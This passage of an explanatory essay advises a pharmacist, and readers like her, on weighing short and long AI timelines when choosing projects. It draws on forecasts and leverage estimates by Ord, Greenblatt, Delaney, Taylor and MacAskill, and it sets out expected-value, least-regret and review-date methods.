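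The advice assumed there was plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. The decade he discussed ended in 2024, and many forecasts have become much shorter, so by his reasoning direct work should now get a larger share of effort. People can also see the danger more clearly now. Someone studying how to contain AI agents, for example, can work from the logs of a real attack.

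The distinction is still useful on a small scale. If the pharmacist writes a detailed manual for the current dispensing software, the next upgrade may make it useless. But after the upgrade, the emergency planner would still trust her, and two colleagues who had learned to run a rehearsal with her would still know how to do it. She should work on building that trust and training those colleagues first.

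### Planning for many dates

In March 2026 Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI. He argues that people should give real weight to both short and long timelines instead of choosing between them. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident about a narrow range of years, and their individual forecasts are also wide. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

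Ord's median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred years away. He applies this forecast to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher and reach readers. He gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within those five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were not a concern.

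Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he could not have matched their donations on his own.

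The 80% figure applies to a project that delivers all its value at once in year five. A long career loses more of its value, because on Ord's odds work done in 2038 has only an even chance of coming in time. Giving What We Can is also a famous success, and most new organisations never grow as it did.

A later transition would also happen in a different world. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, today's leading AI companies may have fallen behind, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want. He advises people to be less keen on plans that depend on current politics, to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late, and to spend less time on daily AI news. Cutting back on the news would probably save the pharmacist an hour a week.

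Ord thinks people should prepare for an early transition even though its timing is uncertain. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he imagines a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town cannot build earthworks to divert the lava within a year, so it needs an evacuation plan. But if it does nothing else, it wastes the extra years it may have. For the pharmacist, the signed order to switch to paper is like the evacuation plan, and persuading the software's maker to build an offline version is closer to the earthworks.

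### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

In a discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents, agreed that forecasts should cover many dates, but he thinks most people should still concentrate on early ones. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thinks people have more leverage if AI comes soon, because fewer others are preparing, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present. In his view, work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

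An invented example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a quick project does three units of good if AI arrives within five years and one unit if it arrives later, while a book that takes five years to write does good only if it comes out before AI arrives. With Ord's one-in-five chance that AI arrives within five years, the quick project does 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units of good on average. The book is the better choice if it would do more than 1.75 units by coming out in time. With Greenblatt's 50%, the quick project averages 2 units, and the book would have to do more than 4.

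Ord and Greenblatt forecast slightly different events, so their forecasts are only roughly comparable. Under either forecast, a book is worth the delay if it is ten times as good as the alternative, but not if it is only slightly better. The two forecasts would lead to different decisions about projects in between.

Ord accepts that early work gets too little attention, and says this neglect sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He thinks governments do far too little to prepare for an early transition. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early AI to betting on it.

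Not all the considerations favour early dates, however. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons on both sides, and the table arranges them by when they matter most.

| Consideration | Favours | Matters most when |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people will have had a chance to help | Early dates | The work has few other volunteers |
| The near future is easier to predict | Early dates | A plan depends on particular technology or politicians |
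| Much of the danger may come with an unusually early transition | Early dates | The overall risk of catastrophe seems low |
| People can change from a short plan to a long one more easily than back | Early dates | The long plan doesn't need an early start |
| Junior people will gain influence | Later dates | Someone is near the start of a career |
| Some tasks need many steps in order | Later dates | The goal is a treaty or a movement |
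| A later government may listen more | Later dates | The present one rejects regulation |
| People may survive only if AI comes late | Later dates | The overall risk of catastrophe seems very high |
| A very good future may need longer preparation | Later dates | The aim is more than avoiding disaster |

Two people with the same timelines can have good reason to prepare for different dates if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, it may happen mostly in cases where AI arrives unusually early, before people are prepared, so anyone who wants to prevent it should prepare for an early transition. But if catastrophe is almost certain when AI comes early, effort may achieve more in later scenarios, where people have some chance of success.

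Delaney finds the reasons for acting early a bit stronger. He tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. Ord's odds would put this between 2031 and 2038. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact at every date. The pharmacist's sum already does this roughly, so she doesn't need to pick a single year and can use Delaney's list to check her leverage estimates.

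### An attempt to estimate leverage

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill try to quantify part of this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought research note (January 2026). They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

For work to prevent an AI takeover, they multiply how much the work reduces the chance of takeover by how good the future would be without one. The second number matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes the world with AI's help. They estimate that number by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on AI not having taken over and on everything in the rows above it having gone well.

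| Probability | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
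| Published result | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but 2035 still comes first and 2045 last.

Her reasoning about the first row explains much of the pattern. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country and, if it does, a 22% chance that a small group seizes control of it. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% chance of the same outcome. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding that outcome. By 2045, she expects the American risk to be only 7%, because takeoff would probably be slower and people better prepared, but she raises China's chance of gaining the lead to 50%. The middle date does best because the American risk is lower than in 2027 and China's chance of gaining the lead is lower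 than in 2045.

On Taylor's results, the future is about 29% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027 (0.27/0.21 = 1.29). Someone should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the chance of takeover by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario. If she could reduce it by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would need to reduce it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 one. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%. Both thresholds assume the two dates are equally likely. If she thought 2035 was twice as likely, she would need to reduce the risk by about 2.6 times as much in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, or 3.1 times as much on MacAskill's.

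MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, mainly because he has a stricter standard for which values are good enough. Their disagreement hardly affects the choice of date, which depends only on how the scenarios compare with each other.

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass the threshold, and so should focus on short timelines. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend very large sums well in a hurry. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively aim at around 2045. Such work matters only if AI doesn't take over, and Taylor and MacAskill think a takeover is less likely if AI comes late.

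They seriously doubt their own numbers and call some of them "illegible guesses". They had expected later dates to look better, and changed their minds partly after considering how much more likely China would be to lead. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The thresholds of 29% and 54% are therefore much too precise for anyone to base a career decision on them.

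Their method is more useful to the pharmacist than their numbers, because the value of her work also depends on other things going right. If the drug wholesaler has only a 50% chance of being able to deliver without its computers, her paper system loses up to half its value in a long outage. Calling the wholesaler might then do more good than a third rehearsal.

### Personal fit and other people's work

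The best kind of work in general may not be the best work for the pharmacist. Suppose an average volunteer does five times as much good per hour on national AI policy as on preparing hospitals. If the pharmacist is average at policy but twenty times as effective as that volunteer in a hospital, she does four times as much good by staying there. She is also more likely to stick with work she likes. If she would run rehearsals for two years but give up reading draft bills after two months, she should lower her estimate of the chance that her policy work succeeds.

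People can also do more good by dividing the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person gives all their time to one scenario. The pharmacist could do six units of good if AI comes soon or three if it comes late, and the pharmacy student could do one unit if it comes soon or eight if it comes late.

| How they use their time | Good done if AI comes soon | Good done if AI comes late |
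|---|---|---|
| Each splits it evenly | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| She prepares for early AI and he for late AI | 6 | 8 |

They do better in both scenarios by specialising, even though each appears to have bet everything on one date. Ord recommended this approach in July. He wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but doesn't think each person has to cover them all. As Delaney observes, staff at leading AI companies should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the odds.

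However, nobody assigns these roles. If a thousand people read that early dates are neglected and all change their plans, early dates will no longer be so neglected. The pharmacist can't find out what everyone else is doing, but she can ask whether anyone in her hospital is preparing for a long outage. If nobody is, her first few hours of work on it may be very valuable. She still has to plan for several dates in her own household, because others in the AI safety community won't cover its expenses.

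### Choices she can reverse

One of Delaney's reasons for starting with short-term work is that it is easier to change later. If the AI transition is slow, there will still be time to make a longer plan, but someone who begins a six-year degree can't get those years back if the transition is fast. The exception is work that nobody can rush at the end, such as building a professional association. Someone who thinks she may need one in 2034 should do a little towards it now.

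Waiting for evidence can be worthwhile when a choice is hard to reverse. Suppose the pharmacist is considering leaving her job for a fellowship in AI policy. Resigning would do 10 units of good if AI is advancing quickly and 8 units of harm if it is not, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Resigning now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 unit. If she waits six months and can then tell which is true, she will resign only if AI is advancing quickly. Even if the delay reduces her gain from 10 units to 7, waiting is worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 units.

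She probably won't get such a clear answer. Ord warns that the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events happen, when it will be too late for most responses. If the evidence after six months is right only three-quarters of the time, the value of waiting falls to about 1.6 units. It would fall below the value of resigning now if she also lost most of the opportunity by delaying. So waiting is sensible only if she knows what she expects to learn and the opportunity will still be there.

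She can often make the choice easier to reverse. She could ask for unpaid leave instead of resigning, keep her pharmacist's licence current, and take a course one module at a time. These precautions have drawbacks, but they let her act sooner on weaker evidence.

### Expected value and least regret

The sum at the beginning is an expected value, an average weighted by probability. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule, based on regret, which is how much worse an action does than the best one available in the same scenario. A person works out each action's regret in every scenario, then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

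In the first example, training is worth one unit less than advocacy if the window lasts one year. Advocacy is worth one unit less than training if the window lasts five years, and eleven less if it lasts fifteen. The least-regret rule favours training because training's largest shortfall is smaller. The rule doesn't depend on the odds, so it would favour training even if she were 95% sure of a one-year window. If she gave 4% to the five-year window and 1% to the fifteen-year one, advocacy would be worth 1.3 units on average and training 0.5. The rule is therefore a poor guide for someone who has any idea of the probabilities.

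In practice, fear of regret often leads people to choose quick projects instead. Ord counts this among the common mistakes in planning around AI. People imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete, so they never start. But feeling foolish afterwards doesn't show that the choice was wrong. Ord estimates that the risk of AI coming first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even by half. The project would still be far better than a quick one if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. Someone who avoids long projects and finds in 2040 that she had time for them may have lost much more than someone whose work became obsolete, though she is less likely to notice because she has no abandoned work to remind her.

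Expected value is a reasonable guide to helping others, because many people are making separate attempts and the successes can make up for the failures. It is a worse guide to the pharmacist's own security, because she has only one household and a large gain in one scenario won't pay her rent in another. She should set aside her emergency savings before she compares her options.

### A procedure with review dates

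A reader of Delaney's list suggested a table with actions as rows, timelines as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell, even if only "high", "medium" or "low". The pharmacist could make one in an evening. This version is invented.

| Action | One-year window | Five-year window | Fifteen-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the paper order signed and rehearse it | High | High | Medium |
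| Help colleagues respond to consultations | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Learn to check AI dosing advice | Low | High | Medium |
| Take a degree in public health | None | Low | High |

The first action does well whichever window she gets, so she can start it without settling her timelines. For the rest, she can use the following procedure:

1. Write down today's date, two or three possible windows and the odds of each. Use different windows for actions whose influence will end at different times.
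2. Set aside the savings, family time and obligations that she won't trade away.
3. List up to six actions, including one she could finish within a month and one that would take years.
4. For each action and window, estimate the chance that she finishes in time and the good it would do. Allow for her own abilities and for what other people are already doing.
5. Work out the totals, then repeat the sum with the odds of someone she respects who disagrees with her, and with her leverage in the shortest window first halved and then tripled.
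6. If the same action stays on top, start it. If the order keeps changing, choose the action that she can most easily reverse.
7. Write down when she will review the plan and what would make her change it sooner.

She does not have to spend all her time on the best option, because the first few hours on a task are usually more productive than later ones. She might spend five hours a week on the paper system, three on learning to check AI advice and one on helping colleagues with consultations, and keep one free for anything urgent.

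Reviews every six months seem about right, so the first could be on 30 June 2027 and the second on 31 December. Opinion about AI can change faster than that. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why many experts' timelines had grown longer, but opinion was already moving the other way by the time he published it. If the pharmacist had rewritten her plan after each change of opinion, she would have finished very little. But fixed dates could make her react too slowly, so she should list a few events that would justify an early review.

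| Observation | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| AI runs an ordinary business profitably for several months without people rescuing it | Give short windows higher odds and drop courses that take more than a year |
| Outside investigators confirm that an AI company has automated its research | Finish whatever can be useful within three months |
| Her state legislature schedules a close vote on an AI safety bill | Spend that month's spare hours on calls and briefings |
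| Every shift has rehearsed the paper system | Keep up the practice and give the remaining hours to the next action |
| Her savings fall below three months' expenses | Cut back on unpaid work until she has rebuilt them |

She should give more weight to evidence from messy work than to another high test score. Wiblin regards the gap between AI performance on clean and messy tasks as one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI, and describes attempts to measure it, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Ord doubts that the training methods behind recent progress in mathematics would easily carry over to such work, because an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one. If AI managers succeed anyway, that should shorten her timelines more than another mathematics prize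 would.

If a predicted event hasn't happened by its date, that is evidence too, and the pharmacist can calculate how much it should change her trust in the forecaster. Qureshi reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. Suppose she trusts Clark and a sceptic who says 10% equally. Clark's forecast implies a 40% chance that it won't happen by then, and the sceptic's implies 90%. If it doesn't happen, her trust in Clark should fall from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. If it does, her trust in him should rise to about 86%. A missed date would give her reason to make longer plans, but not to assume that AI will never arrive.
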